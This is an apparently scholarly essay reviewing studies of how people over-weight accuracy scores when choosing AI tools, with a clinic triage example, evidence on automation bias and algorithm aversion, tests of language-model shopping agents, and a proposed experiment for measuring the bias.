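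People who can't see what an AI system will do seem to assume that it will do roughly what they would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions about money, such as how much to give a stranger. The participants then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made when told to decide for a busy user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. These are four of the nine decisions:

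| Decision | People's own average | Average prediction for the AI | AI's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

(In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.) In all nine decisions, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose themselves than to what the AI chose. In the betting problem, people expected the AI to be bolder than they were, but it was far more cautious.

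People also expected the AI to share their tastes. In the four giving problems, people who gave one more token predicted that the AI would give 0.35 to 0.49 tokens more. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a problem they had never faced themselves, so participants weren't just repeating their earlier answers. The researchers found no evidence that experience with AI made predictions more accurate.

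In a follow-up, 300 other people predicted the choices of fellow participants instead. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Assuming others are like us works fairly well when they are, but people seem to make the same assumption about AI systems that may be quite different.

He and colleagues use a simple model to show how this leads people to delegate too much. Suppose an AI does what the average person wants, Alice wants something 2 units away from that, and the harm to her is the square of the gap. Letting the AI decide does her 4 units of harm. But if she thinks the AI shares 40% of her difference from the average, she expects a gap of 1.2 and a harm of 1.44. If the effort of deciding herself is as bad for her as 2 units of harm, she will delegate and end up 2 units worse off than if she had decided herself.

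In the same model, a better AI can leave people worse off. Suppose the loss from using an AI is the square of its bias, and Bob perceives only half of that bias. He can also take a default option with an average loss of 1, or investigate for himself at a greater loss. An AI with a bias of 2.1 seems to him to have a bias of 1.05 and a loss of 1.10, so he sensibly takes the default. An improved AI with a bias of 1.9 seems to have a loss of only 0.90, so he uses it, and his actual loss is 3.61.

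Participants in the experiment saw the instructions GPT-4o received but none of its choices, so they had little basis for predicting them except what they would choose themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people ignore a misfit they can see. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. The researchers think people will keep projecting their own tastes onto AI even after the gaps they measured have closed, since people with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI.

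People also need a clear idea of what they want before they can notice that an AI is pursuing a different goal. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent given a person's 13 past choices with one given the person's written account of their preferences. The agent given the choices better predicted what the person would want. The gap largely disappeared when an AI that had faced the same environment wrote the account, so words could convey the necessary information, but people often left it out. A director who has never thought about how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed emergency may have similar trouble recognising a tool that gets the balance wrong.

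### Reading good results as good intentions

If people take a good result as a sign that an agent means well, they may find it harder to see that the agent does not serve their goal. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) looked for this effect in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, using data from two earlier experiments with 199 and 159 participants. A simulated robot entered a series of buildings ahead of the participant and advised whether to put on protective gear. Participants who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game, but they also had a reason to work quickly.

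The robot's advice followed a script, so everyone who worked with the same version received the same recommendations. Some people did better than others only because they made different decisions about when to follow them. Afterwards they rated the robot's benevolence from 1 to 7, for example by saying whether it was concerned about their welfare. People who made more correct decisions rated the robot higher, by 0.13 points per additional correct decision in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second.

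The evidence for other traits is weaker. People who did better also rated the robot higher for integrity, which covered its consistency, values and principles, but only in the first experiment. The link with ability was weak in the second experiment, and only 78 people answered all the ability questions in the first.

Nobody assigned good or bad results at random, so the link might have another cause. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's mood may have affected their ratings, or that people who did badly preferred to blame the robot. Their figures for the second experiment also allow a more reasonable explanation. Each additional piece of bad advice people ignored went with a benevolence rating about 0.22 points higher, while each additional piece of good advice they followed made almost no difference. People who trusted the robot and died felt the harm of its bad advice more directly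 than people who ignored that advice, so it isn't obviously irrational for them to like the robot less.

The good results in these experiments were also the participant's own, whereas a score describes the option. If the effect carries over, a director who sees 96% may conclude that tool A's makers care about the same patients the clinic does, and so never ask which patients it misses. The score would then be a cause of the failure to notice. To test this, researchers would need to show people the same behaviour with different scores and ask what they think the agent is trying to do.

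### When the misfit is plain

In the clearest case of people rejecting a misaligned option, they didn't have to infer anything. For her master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (2024), Jessica Lee asked 132 people to imagine being a doctor who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the doctor and severity of illness. Participants had to maximize their total points while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points. For each point short of that margin, the clinic would lose 10% of its clients.

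After choosing their patients, participants saw the totals for a selection made by a fictional collaborator, either a person or an automated system. They could switch to that selection or keep their own. Of the 66 participants, 39 switched when the collaborator's selection met the 10-point target, and none switched when it missed the target.

This looks like a strong preference for fit over score. The misaligned collaborators offered the same total as the aligned ones, and only 8 of the 66 people who worked with them had found the best solution on their own. Nearly everyone in the study met the target, so most of the other 58 presumably turned down a higher total than their own.

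But the penalty made the choice easy. The best possible total was 153, and missing the target by one point would cut it to about 138. Participants who fell short of the best total because they put severity first still averaged 146. Anyone who applied the penalty could see that the collaborator's higher total was worth less. Participants saw the misfit as a number on the screen and were told the penalty for it, which is much more help than a buyer usually gets.

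Thirty-eight participants put severity first, although it counted no more than profit towards the total. They lost about 7 points on average by doing so, and several explained that a doctor should always treat the sickest first. They saw that the score undervalued severity and acted on that, against their instructions. However, Lee gave them course credit or entries in a prize draw whatever they scored, so losing points did not reduce their reward.

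People can also learn from experience that a high-scoring option doesn't serve their goal. In Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game, the unpopular partner that ignored participants often took targets they were already chasing. When targets were scarce, participants rated it about as competent as two of the more considerate partners, so they weren't rejecting it for incompetence.

A second agent used the same planning method but avoided any target the human was about to catch. When targets were scarce, 82% of people preferred it to the agent that ignored the human, although the two agents' teams had nearly the same scores. The most popular agent in that condition, chosen 67% of the time, went for the least valuable targets and left the best ones to the human. People's ratings of the agents predicted 84% of choices when targets were scarce, while measures such as the scores and the number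 of stolen targets predicted 62%.

These participants must have noticed how the agent behaved, because it kept getting in their way. But they acted on a mismatch between the agent and their own wish for a decent teammate, not between the agent and the researchers' goal. They also earned $5 whatever the result, and people who would lose money by choosing a weaker partner might put up with a rude one.

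*Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 243 people who negotiated in groups with different kinds of AI help. They strongly preferred an AI that advised them, although the groups gained most when an autonomous AI negotiated for its user. Part of that gain went to people who had no AI help, so someone who preferred the adviser wasn't necessarily giving up much. Participants may also have had trouble seeing how much the whole group gained.

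### Advisers with the right answer or the right reasons

Whether an option serves the goal can depend on what someone wants the AI to do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people and built three AI advisers for each person. For example, someone who cares more about friends than achievement might have to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The first adviser recommends the party because being there shows that you care. The second also recommends the party, but because it is good for your reputation. The third recommends staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

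After each of eight dilemmas, participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time. They chose the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. People looking for advice may want to hear a good case for the other side, and if so, an adviser that disagrees serves them well.

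The preference faded when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. The gap between the adviser that matched both and the one that shared only their reasons shifted by 12.9 percentage points in favour of the one that matched both, though neither ended up with a reliable lead. The share of people who refused all three advisers was 12% when the AI would only advise, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The rise from 12% to 38% is the cleanest comparison because the tasks for advising and acting were the same, while the drafting tasks were different.

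Participants who did let an adviser act for them chose each of the three almost equally often. They showed no sign of favouring the one that matched their values, even though they had seen every adviser respond to eight dilemmas and could look back at a summary. They may not have noticed the pattern in the advisers' responses. The advisers may also have matched them less well than the labels suggest, because Park and colleagues inferred the "right" decision from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do.

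All the choices were hypothetical and none of the advisers had a score. But the refusals show how people who are unsure what an AI will do can protect themselves from a misfit they can't identify, by declining to let it act. An experiment that forces a choice between two agents removes this option. The clinic director may also be able to decline, if the nurses can go on sorting patients themselves.

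### An early task with two separate goals

To find out whether a score distracts people from the goal, researchers need options that rank differently on the two. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, had a suitable set of agents. They trained three to play Ms. Pac-Man for different rewards and measured each over 50 games:

| Agent's reward | Average points | Average steps survived |
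|---|---|---|
| The game's own points, with the most for eating ghosts that have turned blue | 2,036 | 708 |
| Eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Staying alive | 944 | 6,490 |

The agent with the fewest points survived about nine times as long as the one with the most. For each agent, participants saw five typical situations and what it did in them. They were then asked two separate questions about each pair: which agent they would want to play for them to get more points, and which to survive longer. The researchers left out the survival question for the first two agents, which lasted almost equally long.

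Some participants also saw altered images showing what would have made an agent act differently. Those who saw images made by the better of two methods averaged 1.65 points out of 3 on a test of how well they understood each agent's priorities, compared with 0.8 for people who saw no altered images. But they were no better at choosing the right agent for scoring points or surviving. Each group had only 23 to 30 people, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

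Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game well enough to judge what a strategy will lead to. The reckless agent collects more points because hunting blue ghosts earns so many, but many people assume that an agent that stays alive longer will score higher. A director could likewise know that tool A rarely flags anyone without realising that it must therefore miss most emergencies.

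The researchers cropped the score from the screen so that people couldn't read off which agent was ahead. This made sense for testing explanations, but it also meant that participants never had to choose between an agent with a visibly better score and one that better served the goal. Those who picked the wrong agent for survival had misjudged the agents, because they had no score to follow.

Much of the difference between these studies' results is probably due to how easy it was to see that an option did not serve the goal. People often failed to identify aims that they had to infer from an agent's behaviour, but they readily rejected an option when the problem was visible on the screen or kept getting in their way. But the studies in which people did badly also mostly asked for judgments, while those in which they did well asked for choices and gave people little or no reason to care about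 the points they passed up.

Even when people see a misfit, they may not give it the right weight. Everyone in the hotel experiment could see both the price and the rating, yet the format still affected their choices.

None of these studies combines a real stake in the goal, a higher score on the option that serves it worse, and a comparison that varies only how easy the misfit is to see. Researchers could run such a test with Huber's agents by putting the scores back on the screen, paying participants according to how long their chosen agent survives, and showing the survival times to only half the participants. They would also need to ask participants which agent they expect to survive longer. Those who pick the top scorer because they expect it to survive longer have missed the misfit, while those who pick it expecting it to die first have seen the misfit and discounted it.

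## Does advice from an AI system strengthen the pull of the score?

The accuracy rate can keep influencing the clinic after it buys the tool. Nurses see the tool's output for every patient and have to decide each time whether to check it. The director may also have asked an AI assistant which tool to buy. In both situations, someone who trusts the machine because of its score may check its advice less. But people also reject good advice from algorithms, sometimes for sound reasons.

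### What happens when people stop checking

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of *omission*, a person fails to act because the system didn't alert them. In an error of *commission*, a person acts on wrong advice, even when other information in front of them contradicts it. Nurses who relied completely on tool A would make 35 errors of omission and 5 of commission among 1,000 patients. With tool B, they would make 5 of omission and 95 of commission.

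Both kinds come from reduced checking, and the harm depends on the tool. Suppose nurses carefully check the patients a tool hasn't flagged and catch 60% of the urgent cases among them. They would find 21 of the 35 that A misses and 3 of the 5 that B misses. If they stopped checking, the clinic would miss 21 more urgent patients with A but only 3 more with B. A clinic that bought the wrong tool would therefore also suffer more harm from automation bias.

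The accuracy rate could easily encourage nurses to stop looking. When tool A doesn't flag a patient, it is right 96.4% of the time (945 of 980), but 95% of the clinic's patients can wait anyway. The chance that a patient is urgent falls from 5% to only 3.6% when A doesn't flag them, compared with 0.6% when B doesn't.

Automation bias overlaps with performance bias here because a stated accuracy rate is a score, as is the confidence figure that some systems attach to each answer, such as "92% likely to be urgent". A nurse who accepts a wrong answer because they give such a figure too much weight shows both biases, but either can occur without the other.

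*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias as a cause of over-compliance with an algorithm's recommendations, and algorithm aversion as a cause of under-compliance. Compliance can be too high or too low only relative to some right amount. A nurse who follows every recommendation isn't biased if the tool is better than the nurse at every kind of case and checking would only waste time.

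### Advice without a score

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Participants saw a table and a proposed value, but no accuracy rate, and marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves to control the mistakes. They judged each participant on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

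Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. This requirement made them reject fewer values, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid the extra work. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

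The AI's early record made no meaningful difference. Before the seven tables that counted, everyone saw three others, for which the AI's values were either all right or all wrong. Anyone keeping an informal tally should have trusted the AI more if those values were right. Perhaps people didn't keep one, or couldn't tell how the AI was doing. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't spot without applying the definitions in the instructions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either, though it was only 75 pence.

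People's attitudes towards AI mattered more. Some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more of its errors, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct values. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something correlated with them may explain the difference. Still, it seems plausible that people who don't know an AI's accuracy rate fall back on their general opinion of AI.

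In Benk and Miller's experiment, where recommendations lowered people's standard of evidence but not their accuracy, participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Most had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates two things. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells real themes from false ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they need before saying yes. Let *H* be the share of real themes a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones. *Z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

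sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Suppose Anna accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones, which gives her a sensitivity of about 1 and a criterion of 0. Ben accepts 84% of real themes and 50% of false ones. His sensitivity is also about 1, but his criterion is −0.5. If half the themes are real, Anna is right 69% of the time and Ben 67%. Someone who looked only at their accuracy would hardly notice that Ben accepts far more false themes.

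Participants who received a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than those with no AI help. When the recommendation came with an explanation and information about uncertainty, the criterion was 0.34 lower. An AI that let people explore the evidence without recommending an answer made no reliable difference. People who used it averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received a plain recommendation.

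Whether the change was for the worse is less clear. The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people who received recommendations were still quite reluctant to say yes. Whether they should have been more reluctant depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, just as the choice of tool depends on *k*. A clinic that cares most about missed emergencies might want its nurses to call a doctor on less evidence.

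Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their experts were ordinary participants who knew more about the task, and greater knowledge was associated with higher sensitivity but not with a different criterion. This does not show that recommendations moved both groups by the same amount, and we can infer little from it about trained nurses who work with patients every day.

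### Adding a recommendation to a score

A change in Kentucky's bail system comes closer to showing whether advice adds to the influence of a score. Judges there already received an algorithm's prediction of how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again. From June 2011, when the predicted risk was low or moderate, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which came with no such recommendation.

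Lenient decisions became about 50% more common with the recommendation (a rise of 10 to 15 percentage points), although the prediction stayed the same. The recommendation should have made no difference to judges who used the algorithm only as evidence about risk. The relative increase was similar for defendants just below the cut-off for high risk.

Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges cover. If a defendant committed a violent crime after release, a judge who had followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that designed it. This fits the explanation that people follow scores because following them is easy to defend. But the recommendation also had the legislature's authority behind it, so judges may have taken it as a statement of what lawmakers wanted. A suggestion from software alone would carry less weight. The change also does not show that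 judges decided badly, since the lenient decision may have been the better one for many of these defendants.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research which found that having to answer to other people reduces automation bias. Kentucky's judges also had to think about the public, but they moved towards the recommendation. One possible explanation for the difference is that people check more carefully when others can see how well they made the decision, but try to protect themselves from blame when others will see only a bad result. A nurse whose supervisor reviews the reasoning in every case might then check more carefully than one whose supervisor reviews only the cases that went wrong.

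Protection from blame may also have mattered less to some judges than to others. Judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendations, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk scores.

### What people do with a stated accuracy rate

A single accuracy rate can hide large differences in how useful advice is from case to case. Psychology students in Sydney judged whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right, and could get advice from an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time. On easy displays, the students were right about 95% of the time without help, so following the algorithm would have made them less accurate. On hard displays, they did little better than guessing, so following it would have helped a lot.

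The students mostly saw the difference. When they had to wait one second for advice, they asked for it on about 8% of easy displays and on 30% or 40% of hard ones, depending on their training. In a later experiment, students also learned after each round how they and the algorithm had done. Those who received a hint that using the algorithm for hard displays was the best strategy asked for advice on 56% of them, compared with 47% among those who got no hint, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups were right on about 64% of hard displays, but could have reached 70% by always following the algorithm.

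These students gave the 70% too little weight, if anything, and largely ignored it where it didn't apply. But they had practised on easy displays and knew how well they could do alone, whereas someone who reads "96%" in a brochure has had no such practice. Every student also knew the algorithm's accuracy, so the experiments can't show how people would have behaved without knowing it.

Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey in which people preferred whichever decision-maker was more accurate, cheaper and faster, whether it was a person or an algorithm. They chose humans more often as the stakes rose, and they tended to stay with the type of decision-maker they already had. Preferring the more accurate option is sensible when accuracy is the main difference between the two, so these choices are not evidence of performance bias.

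Older research suggests that numbers can also impress people who don't know what they mean. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no AI background. The robots made identical moves. One gave reasons for each move in plain English, another only announced the move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers came from the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, but participants didn't know that.

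The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they rated it as more intelligent. Many thought the numbers would help them find faults, although the numbers couldn't show why the robot preferred one move to another. The people without AI training were more impressed by output they couldn't understand. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. They generally preferred the robot that announced its moves, but didn't rate it as more intelligent.

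Both groups still ranked the robot that gave reasons above the one that gave numbers. Participants also had nothing to lose by trusting the wrong robot, and the numbers were not scores, since nobody presented them as a measure of performance.

An earlier field study cited by Ehsan and colleagues is closer to the clinic's problem. In it, business analysts used an AI system's accuracy to judge whether it was good or bad overall, while data scientists looked at accuracy for clues about the kinds of mistakes the system made. The clinic director needs to read accuracy as the data scientists did, but most buyers of medical software are presumably more like the business analysts.

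Sellers can benefit from the appeal of numbers without offering an accuracy rate. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the one claiming that "objective, quantifiable data" was the best way to choose whom to date, even though that claim included no information about how well this algorithm worked.

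### Rejecting the more accurate algorithm

Machine advice does not always strengthen the influence of a score. *Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people often avoid an algorithm even when its record is better than their own. In five experiments, people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done. They then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, which in most of the experiments meant their own. The model was more accurate in every experiment. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the task about students, and 90–97% more in a task about air travel.

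People who had seen the model's forecasts and the true outcomes were less likely to bet on it than people who knew it only from a description as a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts. Yet among those who had seen both the model and a person make forecasts, 83% had seen the model do better. Seeing a person make mistakes had much less effect on whether participants bet on that person.

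A model's record is a kind of score, so these people seem to have given a score too little weight. But they saw individual forecasts beside the correct answers, and a few bad misses may be easier to remember than a better average. A brochure that gives only the average shows no misses. This might help explain how the same person could distrust a forecasting model after watching it and be impressed by a product's accuracy rate.

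The students in Sydney also saw their algorithm make mistakes, yet many who got bad advice early on still asked for help with hard displays later. They knew in advance that the algorithm would be wrong 30% of the time. They could also decide for each display whether to use it, whereas people in Dietvorst and colleagues' student task had to choose one forecaster for all ten forecasts. Either difference could explain why early mistakes put the Sydney students off less.

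Across studies, people seem averse to algorithms only in some cases. According to MIT Sloan (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't require personal treatment. A score can show capability, but whether a task requires personal treatment is closer to a question of fit. People can misjudge this, for example by insisting on a human doctor's judgment of a skin blemish when a scan would settle the matter better.

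Sunstein and Gaffe list other causes of aversion to algorithms, including a wish to stay in control, moral discomfort with being judged by an algorithm, and the belief that some experts know things an algorithm doesn't. Whether rejecting the algorithm is a mistake depends on the cause. A patient who wants a say in their own treatment has a goal that the algorithm's accuracy doesn't measure, but a patient who overestimates what the doctor knows is misinformed.

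### When the algorithm answers a different question

Lowens argues in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* that people may reject an accurate algorithm because it does only part of the job, a problem Lowens calls *task mismatch*. In most experiments on algorithm aversion, the human and the algorithm perform the same task, which is rare outside the laboratory. A nurse who sorts patients also notices when someone is too confused to describe their symptoms, or calms a frightened parent. A manager who replaced the nurse with a very accurate sorting tool would lose that work, and staff could be right to object even if they accepted all the claims about the tool's accuracy.

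To test the idea, Lowens told people about an algorithm that was far better than judges at predicting whether defendants would miss their trial, then asked them whether judges or the algorithm should decide who is released before trial. Many of those who preferred judges worried that the algorithm couldn't do everything a judge does.

Task mismatch is a form of poor fit, so these people were acting like a director who passes over tool A because of the patients it misses. The result also gives researchers a reason not to count every rejection of a more accurate algorithm as a bias. However, concern about the judge's wider role is a respectable reason to give in a survey, and some participants may have disliked the algorithm first and found the reason afterwards.

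Judges don't necessarily use their wider role well, either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm in the cases where they overrode its recommendation. The other 10% did better because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, the algorithm's prediction also matches their goal more closely, so better predictions should count for more.

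Nurses at a hospital could likewise be right that the tool misses part of their job, but still be wrong in most of the cases where they overrule it.

### AI agents that choose by ratings

Advice can also pass on the influence of a score if the adviser is swayed by scores. Cherep, Ma and colleagues tested this in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) with 17 language models that shopped on a simulated website. Each model saw the pages of two similar products and put one in the basket. The researchers varied which product had the better customer rating, the lower price or a promotional line such as "This product is a best seller!"

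A higher rating made 14 of the 17 models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The ratings in each pair differed by at most 10 points out of 100. In a separate test, larger gaps didn't make the effect much stronger, so the models seem to have responded mainly to which product had the higher rating. When the ratings were equal, most models relied on price instead. Llama 4 Maverick then became 93 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product.

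Thirty people each made 50 choices of the same kind, and a higher rating made them only 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, a difference that could have been due to chance. The models followed ratings more closely, and Cherep and colleagues conclude that they are far more biased than people, but the comparison doesn't establish how much of the difference was bias. The human sample was small, and people could follow their own tastes, while the models were choosing for a user they had no information about. A customer rating may be among the best evidence available in that position, although Cherep and colleagues point out that ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality.

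Describing the user's preferences to the models is a better test of whether they overweight ratings. When the instructions described a user who "doesn't put much stock in what other customers think", ratings largely stopped influencing the models' choices and price had more effect. With a user who valued highly rated products, the models followed ratings closely and gave price little weight. They adjusted to the user, but they tended to swing between largely ignoring ratings and following them closely, rather than changing the balance moderately.

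In the clinic, this could replace one misleading score with another. Suppose the director tells an AI assistant that finding urgent patients is what matters, and the assistant starts ranking tools by the number of urgent patients they find instead of by accuracy. It would then recommend a tool that flags everybody, which misses no one but raises 950 false alarms. That tool is better than B only if 5*k* + 95 > 950, that is, if a missed case is worse than 171 false alarms.

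Newer models may do better. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the correct answers. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet on one of them. The algorithm was the better predictor in half the trials, but models from 2024 bet on it about 70% of the time when the predictions were about students' performance. When asked directly, the same models generally expressed more trust in human experts.

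In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. These models were much better at picking the stronger predictor, whether it was a human or an algorithm. But the more accurate predictor was always the right one to bet on in that test, so a model could pass it easily and still recommend tool A.

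## How an experiment can measure the bias and separate the explanations

To measure performance bias, an experimenter has to fix the goal, know which tool serves it better, and have each person choose many times between tools that differ in known ways. A single choice, such as the clinic director's purchase, can't show whether the person is biased. To find the cause, the experimenter also has to change one feature of the choice and see whether people give the score less weight.

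### Paying people for the goal

An experiment could have each participant run a clinic and choose between pairs of tools. For each tool, participants see its accuracy in a test on 1,000 patients and how many of the 50 urgent patients it missed. At the end, the experimenter picks one of each participant's choices at random and pays them $2 minus the cost of the chosen tool's mistakes. A missed urgent patient costs 3.5 cents and every six false alarms cost 5 cents, so one missed patient costs as much as 4.2 false alarms. In one pair, tool A's mistakes cost $1.27 and tool B's cost 97 cents, so anyone who picks A gives up 30 cents.

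Participants can work this out from what they see. A tool with 96% accuracy made 40 mistakes, and if 35 of those were missed patients, the other 5 were false alarms. Experiments often give participants too little information. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the model is right 80% of the time and show its confidence in each prediction, but never say how often flights are late. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell which flights to book, so the researchers can't fairly conclude that anyone relied on the model too much.

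Researchers should judge people's choices by the same rule that sets their pay. If the experimenter paid for accuracy but judged choices by the number of missed patients, participants who did what they were paid to do would look biased. Paying directly in cents also helps, because points that convert into cents would give people another number to maximize.

Researchers rarely take this much care over pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of online workers making decisions with AI. Only 52 of the papers mentioned a bonus, and researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb. Only five discussed how the researchers had explained the pay to participants, and in a couple of cases the scheme they described was not the one they used.

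Participants should have to calculate what one of the tools would earn them before they choose, because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, any test for a bias also tests whether people understood the task. Even those who understand it may start with mistaken beliefs, misread the figures or combine them badly. Or they may know which tool pays more and still not choose it.

The experimenter can sometimes identify that last group by asking participants how likely it is that tool A pays more, and charging them the square of their error. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the honest answer loses less money. A participant who picks A despite being confident that B pays more has noticed that the better score doesn't match the better payoff.

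### Finding the better option without asking people what they like

The tools in this experiment are invented, so the experimenter knows how well each one serves the goal. With real AI systems, an experimenter might ask people which one they find more helpful and count the winner as the better fit. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether that works in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They had 126 people answer 300 maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by AI models. Each question had two plans. Participants said which one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, and then received one of the two at random.

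The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Guessing would have picked the more helpful plan 50% of the time.

Some people are simply better at trivia, so comparing raw results could confuse a good plan with a good player. Balepur and colleagues dealt with this by using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. Let *θ* be a person's skill, *β* the difficulty of a question when they use a particular plan, and *γ* how sharply the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones. Then

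chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*γ*(*θ* − *β*))).

With *γ* at 1, a person whose skill is 1 will be right 73% of the time if the plan lowers the difficulty to 0 and 50% of the time if the plan leaves it at 1, so the first plan is more helpful. The full model also includes how long people took on correct answers.

On average, only about seven people used each plan, so some of the verdicts about which plan was better must have been due to chance. That would pull the agreement towards 50%. But people also did about equally well whether they received the plan they had picked or the one they had turned down, and that comparison doesn't depend on the verdicts.

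People seem to have judged the plans partly by surface features. For example, they preferred shorter plans, although length didn't predict which maths plans helped. For a trivia question about Andrew Stanton's notable works, they preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned "major films". Searching for a hit led five people to an irrelevant page, and only 67% of those who used that plan answered correctly, compared with 100% of those who used the other.

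This result means that an experimenter who measured fit by asking people which option they liked might be wrong almost half the time. Assigning the options at random and recording how well people do is slower, but it measures fit directly. The result is not evidence of performance bias, because the plans had no scores.

### Turning choices into weights

The choice model needs units. Let one unit of score be six points of accuracy, which is A's lead over B, and one unit of fit be 30 fewer missed patients, which is B's advantage over A. Then

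log-odds of choosing A = *w*<sub>S</sub> × (A's score − B's score) + *w*<sub>F</sub> × (A's fit − B's fit).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. They are zero when both choices are equally likely. The weights *w*<sub>S</sub> and *w*<sub>F</sub> measure how strongly score and fit influence the person's choice, and the experimenter estimates them from many choices.

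The pay determines the ratio the weights should have. An extra unit of score, with fit unchanged, means 60 fewer false alarms and is worth 50 cents, so *b* is 0.5. An extra unit of misfit, with accuracy unchanged, replaces 30 false alarms with 30 missed patients and costs 80 cents, so *d* is 0.8. The warranted ratio of the weight on score to the weight on misfit is *b*/*d*, or 0.625.

Suppose the experimenter finds that *w*<sub>S</sub> is 1.2 and *w*<sub>F</sub> is 0.8. Their ratio is 1.5, so the score gets 2.4 times the relative weight it should. At the warranted ratio, six points of accuracy make up for just under 19 extra missed patients, but these participants act as if six points made up for 45.

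When they choose between A and B, A is one unit ahead on score and one behind on fit. The log-odds are 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so they choose A about 60% of the time although B pays more. The table compares them with people who give fit the same weight but the score only its due, with *w*<sub>S</sub> at 0.5:

| A's lead in accuracy | Urgent patients A misses, compared with B | Tool that pays more | A chosen, biased weights | A chosen, warranted weights |
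|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 30 more | B, by $0.30 | 60% | 43% |
| 3 points | 45 more | B, by $0.95 | 35% | 28% |
| 9 points | 15 more | A, by $0.35 | 80% | 59% |
| 6 points | 30 fewer | A, by $1.30 | 88% | 79% |

The people in the last column have no bias, yet they choose A over B 43% of the time because their choices are noisy. Counting bad choices would therefore overstate the bias. It could also understate the bias, since the biased group does better in the bottom two rows, where the option with the better score is also the right choice.

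The ratio avoids both problems. If the biased participants became more consistent, and both their weights doubled, they would choose A over B 69% of the time, but the ratio would still be 1.5.

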